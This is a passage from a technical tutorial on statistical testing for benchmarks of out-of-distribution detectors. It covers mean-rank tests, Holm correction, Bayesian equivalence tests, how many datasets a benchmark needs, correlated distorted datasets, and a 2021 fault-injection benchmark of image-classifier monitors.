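A detector's mean rank depends on which other detectors are in the study. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) argues that this dependence makes tests such as Nemenyi's unsuitable for pairwise comparisons.

The three-detector example has this problem. A beat B on five of the six datasets and also beat C on five, but the gap in mean rank between A and C is twice the gap between A and B because B usually ranked between them. If the same pattern of ranks repeated over 12 datasets, A would have ten wins and two losses against each of the other two detectors, but only its lead over C would be significant under the Nemenyi test.

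Benavoli and colleagues constructed a more extreme case with 20 datasets. Algorithm A scores 50% on ten of them and 80% on the other ten, and B does the reverse. When only these two are compared, p is 1. Suppose three more algorithms are added that all fall between B and A on the ten datasets where B wins, but never between them on the other ten. Each of B's wins is now worth four rank places, and each of A's only one. The mean ranks become 4.0 for A and 2.5 for B, and the gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference of about 1.4. B would therefore be significantly better according to the test, although neither algorithm's results have changed.

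This can easily happen in a paper that introduces a new detector, because such papers often include several weaker versions of the detector to show what each part contributes. When the new detector beats an established rival, the weaker versions may also beat the rival and widen the gap in rank. When the rival wins, the weaker versions rank below both detectors, and the gap stays at one rank. The extra versions therefore make the new detector's lead look larger.

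The mean-rank test can also miss a difference between two algorithms because of the other algorithms in the comparison. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two algorithms with clearly different performance alongside three much better ones. The sign test detected the difference between the two in 94% of simulations, and the mean-rank test in fewer than 5%.

They found the same inconsistency in real results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared naive Bayes with an extension of it, hidden naive Bayes, in every group of four that included both. The difference was significant in seven of the ten groups. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 in every group, because it uses only the results of the two classifiers being compared.

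#### Pairwise tests with Holm's correction

Benavoli and colleagues recommend running a Wilcoxon or sign test on each pair and then correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and requires every p-value to be below the result. *Holm's correction* also keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%, but it relaxes the requirement step by step:

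1. Sort the h p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/h, the next with 0.05/(h − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is too large. That difference and all the remaining ones are not significant.

Demšar compared three tuned versions of the decision-tree program with the untuned one and got p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Bonferroni's limit for three tests is 0.0167, so only the smallest p-value is significant. Holm's limits, from the smallest p-value to the largest, are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the two smallest are significant. Since Holm's correction finds every difference that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, there is little reason to use Bonferroni's except simplicity.

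Testing whether a new detector beats nine others takes nine tests, while comparing all ten with each other takes 45. For comparisons of all pairs, García and Herrera (2008) describe more powerful procedures than those Demšar covers, meaning that they can detect more differences. García and Herrera also show how to report adjusted p-values, which already include the correction for multiple tests, so readers can compare them directly with 0.05.

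Pairwise tests don't always produce more significant results. If the ranks in the example repeated over 12 datasets, one detector in each pair would win on ten datasets and lose on two, giving a sign-test p-value of 0.039. This is above Holm's first limit of 0.0167, so even the difference between A and C would no longer be significant. A Wilcoxon test could give a different result, depending on the sizes of the differences.

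### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A p-value above 0.05 can mean that two detectors perform nearly the same, or that the data are too few or too variable to separate them. For example, the 2016 tutorial by Benavoli and colleagues compares naive Bayes with an extension called AODE. On one medical dataset, the two classifiers' accuracies almost always differed by less than one percentage point, and p was 0.62. On another, the differences varied much more widely, but p was 0.60.

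A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. No two methods perform exactly alike, so almost any difference becomes significant with enough data. On a third dataset, the difference was well under a point, but p fell from 0.077 with 15 cross-validation results to 0.048 with all 100.

The tutorial therefore recommends choosing a *region of practical equivalence* (ROPE), a range of differences too small to matter. For classification accuracy, it uses differences of up to one percentage point in either direction. Bayesian methods then estimate the probabilities that the first method is better by more than this margin, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

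Benavoli and colleagues applied a Bayesian version of the corrected t-test to 540 comparisons between classifiers, each cross-validated on a single dataset. They required a probability of at least 95% for any conclusion. In 341 comparisons, the ordinary corrected t-test was not significant. Under the Bayesian test, only 22% of these showed practical equivalence, and the rest were inconclusive. Of the 199 differences that were significant under the ordinary test, the Bayesian test classified 71% as large enough to matter, 3% as practically equivalent and 26% as undecided.

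#### The Bayesian signed-rank test

For many datasets, the *Bayesian signed-rank test* uses the same differences as the Wilcoxon test. Let z₁ to z_q be the differences on q datasets, and r the margin. The method works as follows:

1. Add one artificial difference, z₀ = 0, which represents a weak initial assumption that the methods are equivalent.
2. Give all the differences random weights that add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, in which z₀ counts as half a dataset. They represent uncertainty about how common each kind of dataset is.
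3. Take every possible pair of differences, including each difference with itself, and multiply their weights. Add up these products separately for pairs whose average is below −r, between −r and r, and above r.
4. Record which of the three totals is largest.
5. Repeat with new weights many times. The share of repetitions in which a total is largest is the probability of that conclusion.

In symbols, the total for practical equivalence is

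θ_equal = sum over i and j of w_i × w_j, for all pairs with −2r ≤ z_i + z_j ≤ 2r

Benavoli and colleagues ran 150,000 repetitions in less than a second. The artificial difference had little influence. Replacing it with an extreme value in either direction changed the probabilities by less than five percentage points. Unlike the Wilcoxon test, this method doesn't assume that the differences are distributed symmetrically.

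#### The hierarchical test

The signed-rank test uses one average difference per dataset, so a precise result counts as much as a noisy one. The *hierarchical test* uses all the cross-validation results. It assumes that each dataset i has its own true difference μ_i, and that these true differences vary around an overall average μ₀:

results on dataset i ~ Normal(μ_i, σ_i²), with correlation between folds

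μ_i ~ Student's t(μ₀, σ₀, ν)

The model estimates everything together, pulling the noisiest estimates towards the overall average. The t distribution's wide tails limit the influence of unusual datasets. The model outputs the probability of each conclusion for a new dataset of the same kind.

The table shows results for five pairs of classifiers on 54 datasets. The last two columns give the probabilities, in percent, that the first classifier is better, that the two are practically equivalent and that the second is better.

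| Classifiers | Wilcoxon p | Bayesian signed-rank | Hierarchical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree and a "grafted" version of it | < 0.001 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes and AODE | < 0.001 | 0 / 10 / 90 | 0 / 28 / 72 |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0 / 96 / 4 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes and decision tree | 0.463 | 23 / 0 / 77 | 20 / 1 / 79 |
| AODE and decision tree | 0.077 | 91 / 3 / 6 | 46 / 51 / 3 |

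The difference between the two decision trees is statistically significant but practically negligible, because the grafted version is consistently better by tiny amounts. The differences within two other pairs are far from significant. AODE and hidden naive Bayes are practically equivalent, while naive Bayes and the decision tree almost certainly differ on a typical dataset, though it is less clear which is better.

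The Bayesian tests give conflicting results for AODE and the decision tree. Benavoli and colleagues attribute such conflicts to noise in the cross-validation results. They prefer the hierarchical test because only it takes this noise into account, although it took about three minutes per analysis.

These methods require the tester to choose a margin, and one percentage point may be a poor choice for AUROC. An improvement from 99.0% to 99.5% falls within that margin but halves the share of ID and OOD pairs that the detector puts in the wrong order. The tester should set the margin before seeing the results, since a wider one makes equivalence easier to show. Benavoli and colleagues make no formal correction for multiple comparisons. They rely on the margin to limit false findings of a difference, which may be less reassuring when a study compares dozens of detectors.

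### Groups of tied detectors: a 2026 study

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used rank tests to find groups of leading detectors instead of a single winner. They tested about 20 detectors and many variants on a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of other images. The ID data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and the 200-class TinyImageNet.

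The researchers sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the ID data, measured with CLIP, a network that links images and text. Their main measures were AURC and AUGRC, which are lower for better detectors. Both describe a system that accepts the most familiar-looking inputs first. AURC averages the error rate among accepted inputs over all possible thresholds, while AUGRC averages accepted errors as a share of all inputs. For OOD detection, they left out ID images that the classifier misclassified, so flagging them did not improve a detector's score.

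The comparison had four steps:

1. Rank the detectors within each *block*, a combination of conditions such as the OOD dataset, the training method and the measure.
2. Run the Friedman test on the ranks.
3. If it is significant, compare every pair with *Conover's test* and apply Holm's correction.
4. Find every largest possible group in which no two detectors differ significantly.

Conover's test usually detects more differences than Nemenyi's because it estimates the noise from the ranks themselves. In its standard form,

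t = |R_i − R_j| / √(2W / (N(N − 1)(k − 1)))

where W is the sum of squared differences between each detector's individual ranks and its mean rank. Consistent rankings make W small, so a smaller gap becomes significant. The test still uses mean ranks, however, so the objection about other detectors in the study applies to it too. That matters here because many of the entries were variants of the same detectors.

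Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier illustrate the procedure with six detectors that had to separate a CIFAR-10 classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. Three training methods with five runs each gave 15 blocks. The Friedman statistic was 46.2, with a p-value of about 8 in a billion, and the follow-up produced five overlapping groups:

- GEN (an entropy score) and a learned confidence score;
- the learned confidence score and the maximum softmax probability;
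- the maximum softmax probability and CTM (similarity to a typical member of a class);
- CTM and fDBD (distance to the classifier's decision boundary);
- Energy alone.

The simplified ranking includes only groups with no member in common, chosen starting from the best. It puts GEN and the learned confidence score first, the maximum softmax probability and CTM second, and Energy third. fDBD is missing because the only other detector in its group was already in a better group, so the full list of groups is more informative than the simplified ranking. All 15 blocks came from CIFAR-10, so the tiny p-value is strong evidence about retraining on that dataset but not about other datasets.

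In the full study, the leading group depended on the task and the network. Scores based on class probabilities, such as GEN and the maximum softmax probability, were best at finding ordinary classification errors on both networks. For OOD images, the main results were:

| Network | Near OOD data | Middle and far OOD data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | Energy, Max-Logit, NNGuide | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM |
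| Vision transformer | GradNorm, kernel PCA | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

NNGuide combines a classifier's score with similarity to the nearest training images. GradNorm uses the size of the gradient at the network's last layer. Kernel PCA fits a curved surface to the training activations and measures how badly that surface reconstructs an input's activations.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference between networks to how their activations are arranged. In the convolutional network, the activations for images of a class lay close to their class average, and these averages lined up well with the classifier's weights. That suits CTM, which compares an input with those weights. The alignment was much weaker in the transformer.

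The leading groups also tended to shrink as OOD data became more distant and the number of classes rose. The researchers took this to suggest that the choice of detector matters more in harder settings. The number of blocks may partly explain the trend, because more blocks make smaller gaps significant. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, for example, the middle category had four OOD datasets and the near category only two. Detectors in the same group may still differ in practice, since the test only failed to find a significant difference between them.

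The study covers only image classification, with two types of network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that the transformer's earlier training data may have included some of the OOD categories, and that another way of measuring distance could move datasets between the near, middle and far groups. They tuned the detectors' settings for AUGRC, so different detectors might do better on another measure. A different follow-up test could also change which detectors count as tied.

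## How many datasets are needed?

Support for a claim about datasets in general depends on the number of datasets tested, so adding inputs to each dataset can't make up for having too few datasets. With a million foggy photographs from one collection, we could measure the difference between two detectors on that collection almost perfectly, but the result would be little help in predicting the difference on snow, or on fog in another collection.

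Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*, express this in terms of variance. The measured difference between two methods changes from dataset to dataset for two reasons:

total variance = variance of the true differences + average variance of the measurement error

Adding inputs to each dataset reduces only the measurement error. Suppose the true differences in AUROC have a standard deviation of 0.08 across datasets, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.06. The total standard deviation is √(0.0064 + 0.0036), or 0.10. Quadrupling the inputs in every dataset would halve the measurement error and reduce the total to about 0.085. Even unlimited inputs would leave it at 0.08.

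A tester with a fixed total number of images should therefore usually spread them over many datasets. With J datasets of n images each, the variance of the average difference is roughly

A / J + B / (J × n)

where A is the variance of the true differences and B depends on how noisy a single image is. The total, J × n, is fixed, so only the first term changes, and it shrinks with every added dataset. In *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy*, Campelo and Takahashi (2018) describe a similar result for optimisation algorithms, which favours running each algorithm once on as many problems as possible. They object that this gives very little information about any one problem.

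Rankings of methods on a single dataset are also unreliable when the test set is small. *PubTables-v2* (2025), a collection for testing software that extracts tables from documents, compares rankings on random subsamples with the ranking on the full test set. In subsamples of 63 items, about 90% of all pairs of models kept their order, but only 67% of pairs with neighbouring ranks did. Fewer than 1% of these subsamples reproduced the whole ranking, and even with 4,000 items only 33% did.

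### Datasets in place of patients

Before a clinical trial, researchers calculate how many patients they need. Boulesteix and colleagues apply the same calculation to comparisons of classifiers, with datasets in place of patients. For two detectors, the tester needs four numbers:

- Δ, the smallest average difference worth detecting;
- σ, the standard deviation of the differences between datasets;
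- the significance level, usually 5%;
- the *power*, which is the probability that the test will find a true difference of size Δ.

The required number of datasets is then approximately

J = (z_level + z_power)² × (σ / Δ)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_level is 1.96, and for 80% power, z_power is 0.84. This makes J about 7.85 × (σ / Δ)². If AUROC differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, detecting an average difference of 0.03 takes 7.85 × 11.1, or about 88 datasets.

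| Average difference in AUROC | Datasets if σ = 0.05 | Datasets if σ = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 197 | 785 |
| 0.03 | 22 | 88 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 32 |

Campelo and Takahashi give the exact calculation for a t-test, which adds about two datasets to each figure. Boulesteix and colleagues use a one-sided test, which only checks whether the new method is better and would need about 69 datasets instead of 88, and 25 instead of 32. If the differences follow a bell curve, the Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more datasets than the t-test, and the sign test about 57% more.

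σ is the hardest number to supply because it depends on which two detectors the tester compares. Boulesteix and colleagues ran four versions of a simple classifier on 50 sets of gene-activity data. The standard deviation of the difference in error rate ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the pair. Versions that used 10 and 20 genes differed by only 0.009 on average, but the difference was consistent enough to be clearly significant. Versions that used 20 and 500 genes differed by 0.007 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06, which was not significant. By the two-sided formula, detecting the first difference takes about 39 datasets and the second almost 580.

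One analysis examined three published comparisons, which had used 6, 7 and 11 datasets, and concluded that most such studies have too little power. With ten datasets and a standard deviation of 0.10, for example, a two-sided t-test has only a 29% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05. If the test did detect it, the reported difference would probably be much larger than 0.05, because the observed average would typically have to exceed 0.07 to be significant.

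Boulesteix and colleagues suggest borrowing more practices from medicine. Testers can run a small pilot study to get a first estimate of σ. They should choose any subgroups of datasets, such as small ones, before seeing the results, and report every subgroup. They should also say which area of application the datasets represent, and never select datasets based on the results.

The calculation assumes that the datasets are a random sample from that area. This is a strong assumption for synthetic OOD data, because a tester who writes 88 distortions samples only from those they could think of and program.

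### Planning for more than two detectors

Comparing more detectors takes more tests, and each test must then meet a stricter significance level. Campelo and Wanner (2019), in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms*, extend the calculation to this case. Under Holm's correction, the smallest of K p-values has to fall below 0.05 / K. A tester who wants at least 80% power for every pair can put this strictest level into the formula. With σ = 0.10, the approximate numbers of datasets are:

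| Comparison | Tests | To detect 0.03 | To detect 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two detectors | 1 | 88 | 32 |
| A new detector against nine others | 9 | 146 | 53 |
| All pairs of ten detectors | 45 | 187 | 68 |

The number of datasets needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. Still, a tester who only wants to know whether a new detector beats its rivals can use about a fifth fewer datasets by not comparing the rivals with each other.

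Planning for the strictest level is cautious because Holm's later tests use looser levels. Campelo and Wanner also offer a method that reaches the desired power on average over the K tests. It starts with a small number of datasets, calculates the power at levels 0.05, 0.05/2, ..., down to 0.05/K, and adds datasets until the average power reaches the target. In their example with a target of 90%, the lowest power of any test settled at about 85%.

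They tried this on a program for scheduling jobs on machines, comparing the full program with 21 versions that each lacked one or two components. They wanted an average power of 80% for differences of half a standard deviation, which required 57 scheduling problems according to the method. Guaranteeing 80% for every test would have taken about 65. Twelve of the 21 differences were significant. They used all 200 available problems in a follow-up study of components that seemed to make no difference. That gave an average power of about 85% for differences of only a quarter of a standard deviation.

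### What rank tests can resolve

Testers who use the Nemenyi test can turn its formula for the critical difference around. For k detectors and a critical difference of CD ranks,

N = q² × k(k + 1) / (6 × CD²)

| Detectors | CD of 1 rank | CD of 0.5 ranks | CD of 0.2 ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 11 | 44 | 275 |
| 5 | 38 | 149 | 931 |
| 10 | 184 | 735 | 4,589 |

These numbers are smaller than a power calculation would give. Suppose that two of three detectors truly differ by one mean rank, and a tester uses 11 datasets. The observed gap will fall below one rank about half the time, and the test will then miss the difference. For 80% power, the tester needs roughly 85% more datasets, or about 20, 81 and 507 for the three gaps in the first row.

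The formula also shows that a typical small study can detect only large differences between detectors. With ten detectors and nine datasets, one detector is significantly better than another only if their average ranks differ by at least 4.5. That is half the largest possible gap of nine ranks, which occurs when one detector always comes first and the other always comes last.

### Evidence from 690 tables

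Power calculations depend on assumptions about how results vary. Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues measured this variation directly in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (August 2026). They ran seven detectors on 690 tables of real data from *MacrOData* (2026), a collection of 2,446 datasets for testing anomaly detectors. These detectors included nearest neighbour, the local outlier factor and isolation forest, which scores a row by how few random splits are needed to separate it from the other rows.

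They varied four choices: the datasets, the performance measure, the detectors' settings and the random seed. For each, they simulated 100 random choices and kept the rest fixed. Unless they were studying the number of datasets, each simulated benchmark used 100 tables. Their measure of *rank instability* is

σ_rank = average over detectors of (standard deviation of the detector's rank over benchmark settings)

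If every benchmark gave the detectors the same ranks, σ_rank would be 0. The observed value was about 0.34, more than a fifth of the 1.51 range in the detectors' average ranks, which ran from 3.37 for nearest neighbour to 4.88 for the worst detector.

Five of the seven detectors each came first in more than 10% of the 1,016 benchmark settings. Trying at most eight random settings was enough to find one where a given competitive detector came first, so a researcher could make almost any decent detector look like the best. The two weakest detectors were exceptions, since one came first only once and the other never did.

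The choice of datasets and the detectors' settings caused most of the instability in the detectors' ranks. The performance measure mattered less, and the random seed hardly mattered. Adding datasets made the ranks more stable, but each addition helped less because the other choices still varied. Klüttermann and colleagues found that using about 200 datasets reduced the total instability to around 0.2, and they recommend using at least that many when computing resources allow.

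Two hundred datasets can separate good detectors from bad ones, but they will often fail to identify the best of several good ones. If the seven detectors' average ranks are evenly spaced, neighbours are about a quarter of a rank apart. With an instability of 0.2 for each detector, two neighbours would still change places in about one benchmark in five. The Nemenyi test would need almost 1,300 datasets for a critical difference of a quarter of a rank.

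### Does the advice apply to image detectors?

The recommendation comes from fast detectors that are fitted separately to each of 690 tables, so each table supplies its own ID data and anomalies. Image studies usually combine a few ID datasets with several OOD datasets each. Testing one CIFAR-10 classifier on two hundred OOD datasets would show which detector suits that classifier, but not which suits an X-ray classifier. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that rankings of detectors based on vision-language models reverse when the ID domain changes.

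Random seeds can also matter more for images, as Szyc and colleagues showed in retraining experiments. Testing many datasets on one trained network does not measure this variation.

Image studies also use far fewer datasets. Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of 56 networks used only eight OOD datasets, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests 21 detectors on a new OOD dataset and compares the results with those on 11 others. For 21 detectors on 11 datasets, the Nemenyi test's critical difference is more than nine ranks. One unusual dataset can also change the results considerably. The network that did best on the other datasets had an average false-positive rate of 21.2% on those, but 65.0% on the new one.

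Some conclusions need fewer datasets. On the new dataset, a Mahalanobis-type detector was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network. If such a lead also held across datasets, a modest number of them would be enough to confirm it. The number 200 depends on how close the seven detectors for tabular data were and how much their results varied, and both could differ for images.

A study in a different field gives a rough idea of how many datasets are needed. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods that learn from recorded data how to control robots and simulated bodies. It ranked the methods on 57 datasets, then on random subsets of them. By both of its summary measures, a method other than the overall winner came first in 25% of subsets with ten datasets, 21% with 15, 15% with 20 and about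 10% with 25.

These percentages are probably too optimistic, because every subset is part of the collection that they compared it with. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables containing text, avoids the overlap by comparing rankings from two subsets with no table in common. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order)

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. Chance affects both subsets, so their rankings should agree less with each other than either does with the ranking on an unlimited supply of similar datasets. Their agreement is therefore a cautious estimate of how reliable one subset is. Repeating the comparison at several subset sizes shows how quickly agreement improves, and *STRABLE* extrapolates the trend to its full 108 tables. Anyone with a few dozen image datasets could do the same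 instead of relying on a number from another field.

Such a check can't show whether the collection represents other kinds of data. When Omi and colleagues grouped their datasets by origin, such as human operators or scripted controllers, rankings agreed less between these groups (average τ of about 0.17) than between random groups of the same sizes (0.26).

### Ten distortions of one dataset

Every calculation so far in this section assumes independent datasets, but distorted versions of the same base dataset are not independent. A tester can easily make 200 datasets by applying 20 distortions to each of ten base datasets. However, the 20 versions of each base contain the same objects, framing and classes, and often share a trained classifier. If detector A does unusually well on one version, it will probably do well on the others.

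The standard correction comes from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. If a study has n datasets, with m versions of each base, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between scores on versions of the same base dataset. For a comparison of two detectors, r has to be the correlation between the *differences* in their scores, because a base dataset's difficulty cancels out if it is equally hard for both.

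The effective number of datasets falls from the number of versions at r = 0 to the number of bases at r = 1. For example, with r = 0.5, forty datasets made from four bases, ten from each, are equivalent to 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about seven, independent datasets.

| Base datasets | Versions of each | Total | Effective number if r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 7.9 |
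| 10 | 4 | 40 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 26.7 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40.0 |

Making more versions of each base soon adds little, because the effective number of datasets can never exceed the number of bases divided by r. With four bases, that limit is eight. If each base had ten versions, matching the 88 independent datasets in the earlier example would take 484 datasets, made from 49 bases.

Ignoring the correlation also produces false findings. In the first row of the table, the true standard error is more than twice the estimate from a test that assumes the 40 datasets are independent. If the two detectors were equally good, that test would give a significant difference at the 5% level about 40% of the time.

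#### How much base datasets matter

Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, produced 25,685 test sets from only 19 base tables. They varied how common the anomalies were, how closely they resembled ordinary rows, how tightly they clustered and how many irrelevant columns the table had. They then ran eight detectors and fitted a statistical model to a transformed AUROC, which explained 50% of the variance. Leaving the choice of detector out of the model lowered this by 5 percentage points, and leaving out the base table lowered it by 24.

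Part of that effect is differences in difficulty, which would cancel out when comparing two detectors on the same tables. But the base also affects which detector does best. Isolation forest had the best average over the full collection. When Emmott and colleagues deliberately picked four bases and kept everything else the same, a form of kernel density estimation had the best AUROC, and a third detector was best by a measure of precision. The full collection averaged more than 1,300 test sets per base, so a study could include thousands of datasets and its result could still depend on which four bases were chosen.

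#### Does the formula work?

The best direct checks come from tests of language models, which often contain many variants of one question. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) drew sets of 100 maths problems and measured how much a model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 when each set had ten variants from each of ten templates.

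Qiu estimated a correlation of 0.74 from a separate group of questions. The simple formula then predicted that the ten-template design would have 2.8 times the standard deviation of the 100-template design, but the measured ratio on new questions was 3.5. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. Each draw in the 100-template design used almost half of the 210 available templates, so the draws overlapped and varied less. A version of the formula that accounts for this predicted the ratio almost exactly.

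The correlation can also be much lower. For programming tasks from 12 software projects, it was typically about 0.03, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation by only 25%. But in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of questions about industrial maintenance, the correlation between questions generated from the same rule is about 0.9, and the set's effective size is about a fortieth of its actual size.

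A tester therefore has to estimate r, and 0.5 is only an illustration. Qiu's programming results suggest that this need not take much new testing. Published results from ten earlier systems predicted the effect of using fewer projects for a typical new system, usually to within 3%, and results from three systems predicted it nearly as well. Researchers could similarly estimate r for a family of distorted images from detectors that others have already tested on it. Individual systems varied, so the estimate is better for planning than for the final analysis.

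### What to do about related datasets

The most effective remedy is to use more base datasets. If a tester can run 40 test sets, two distortions of each of 20 base datasets provide more than three times as much information as ten distortions of each of four.

When the bases are fixed, the simplest analysis is to average the results within each family and run the test on the averages. The table shows made-up differences between two detectors on four bases, each with three distortions.

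| Base | Fog | Blur | Noise | Average difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +5 | +4 | +6 | +5 |
| B | +1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| C | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| D | +4 | +5 | +3 | +4 |

The average difference over all 12 datasets is +2 points. A t-test on the 12 differences gives p = 0.04, but a t-test on the four base averages gives p = 0.30. Differences for distortions of the same base have a correlation of about 0.9, so the 12 datasets are equivalent to only 4.3 independent ones. A Wilcoxon or sign test on four averages cannot reach p < 0.05, because even four wins out of four give a two-sided p-value of 0.125. Both tests need at least six bases to get below 0.05.

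Averaging hides differences between distortions, so a tester who cares about fog should also report the fog results separately. Another option is to keep the individual results but correct the standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related questions. For detectors, the tester subtracts the overall average from every difference, adds up the results within each family, and squares each family's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, with that root then divided by the number of datasets. It grows when versions of the same base tend to deviate in the same direction, because their deviations add up, whereas unrelated deviations largely cancel.

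*Resampling whole families* adapts the bootstrap. The tester draws base datasets at random with replacement and includes both detectors' results on every version of each base drawn. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) compares two language models this way, keeping all test items from the same research paper or project together and repeating the resampling 10,000 times.

This method is unreliable when there are few bases. Four bases allow only 35 different resamples, and one base allows only one. In Qiu's tests, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten maths templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Widening ordinary intervals by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r), with r estimated from other data, raised this to between 93% and 98% in the same kinds of test. A study with very few bases therefore has to get information about how bases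 differ from outside data.

Hierarchical models estimate the variation at each level. For base i and distortion j, a simple version is

difference_ij = μ + base_i + distortion_j + error_ij

The terms for base and distortion are random, each with its own variance, and μ is the average difference the tester wants to know. The distortion term accounts for dependence that the effective-number formula leaves out. Foggy versions of different bases all come from the same fog program, so a detector that happens to respond to that program will do well on all of them. Emmott and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model, in which the effects of the detector and of features such as irrelevant columns could vary from base to base. It explained 73% of the variance in their transformed AUROC, compared with 50% for the simpler model.

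To use such a model, the tester must specify which datasets belong together. For synthetic sets, the maker can record the base and the distortion. Collections from many sources may contain related datasets that nobody has labelled. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) looks for similar relationships among test questions by turning the questions into vectors and grouping those that lie close together, then uses the groups in a Bayesian hierarchical model. It found signs of clustering in every benchmark it examined. But a hierarchical model can't make up for having too few bases. With only four, its estimate of how much bases differ will be very uncertain, and a Bayesian version will depend heavily on the tester's prior assumptions.

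## What did a benchmark of 79 generated datasets show?

The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira, Arlat, Guiochet and Waeselynck was an early attempt to test monitors for image classifiers on many kinds of OOD data. They generated 79 datasets in five categories, ran three monitors on them, and concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than one that raises alarms at random. They used a small network, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. The benchmark's design also has several of the problems described in earlier sections, and the same group later changed much of that design.

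### Testing a monitor by injecting faults

Engineers test fault-tolerant computers by causing faults on purpose, for example by flipping a bit in memory, and then checking whether the safety mechanisms respond. The 2021 benchmark applies this method, called *fault injection*, to monitors. A test of this kind has four parts:

- *Faults* are the problems that the tester introduces, in this case OOD images.
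- *Activity* is the normal work that the system does while faults occur. Here, a classifier sorts German traffic signs or CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.
- *Readouts* are the raw records of each run, such as the classifier's answer, the monitor's alarm, and the time and memory used.
- *Measures* are the numbers that the tester calculates from the readouts, such as the false-positive rate or MCC.

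A tester who keeps the readouts can switch to a different measure later without rerunning the test. For example, the tester could judge alarms by whether the classifier made an error instead of by whether the images were OOD.

### The three monitors

Each monitor uses a different source of information. ALOOC uses the input image. It trains a separate network to turn a noisy image into one that resembles a known class, and raises an alarm if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original.

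Outside-the-box monitors the classifier's internal activations. For each class, it clusters the training images' activation vectors and records every neuron's lowest and highest value in each cluster, which together form a box. If the classifier classifies a new image as a stop sign but the image's activations lie outside all the stop-sign boxes, the monitor raises an alarm. A single neuron can be enough to put an image outside a box, so using more neurons can produce more false alarms. With 100 neurons that each had an independent 0.5% chance of leaving their range on an ordinary image, 39% of ordinary images would raise an alarm. Real neurons are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower.

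ODIN, described in the first section, uses the classifier's output. Ferreira and colleagues did not use OOD data to tune any of the monitors, including ODIN, which its inventors had tuned with OOD data.

The group also measured time and memory, because a monitor has to share a vehicle's computer with the classifier. ODIN stores almost nothing, but it runs the classifier twice on each image and calculates a gradient between the two runs. ALOOC needs a second network. Outside-the-box stores only two numbers per neuron for each box, and comparing an image with the boxes takes little time.

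### The cost on ordinary images

The study found no significant difference between the three monitors. On unaltered images of traffic signs, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96, but adding a monitor lowered the MCC of the whole system to between 0.50 and 0.64, depending on the monitor.

An MCC of 0.96 with 43 classes means that the classifier got about 4% of the signs wrong, so a monitor had few mistakes to catch and many correct answers it could cancel. If the MCC calculation treats a cancelled answer as an extra class that is always wrong, and alarms are spread evenly over the images, a system MCC of 0.64 means that the monitor cancelled about 38% of the answers, and an MCC of 0.50 means about 56%. Even if the monitor caught every mistake, roughly nine in ten of its alarms would have cancelled a correct answer.

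This finding doesn't depend on how the group generated its OOD data, because it involves none, but it does depend on the thresholds.

### How do the datasets add up to 79?

The group applied 19 transformations at two intensities to two base datasets, which made 76 datasets. Three novelty pairs bring the total to 79, so the count doesn't include separate adversarial datasets, although adversarial attacks are one of the five categories.

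One explanation is that the 19 transformations include the attacks. But they may instead be the corruptions in the standard CIFAR-10-C collection, which also number 19. The documentation for the detectors software library lists those corruptions, which include fog, snow, blur and several kinds of noise, but no attacks, black frames, shifted rows or rotations. If the benchmark had used exactly those 19, it would have had no anomalies either. So either its 19 are a different set that covers four categories, or the true total is higher than 79.

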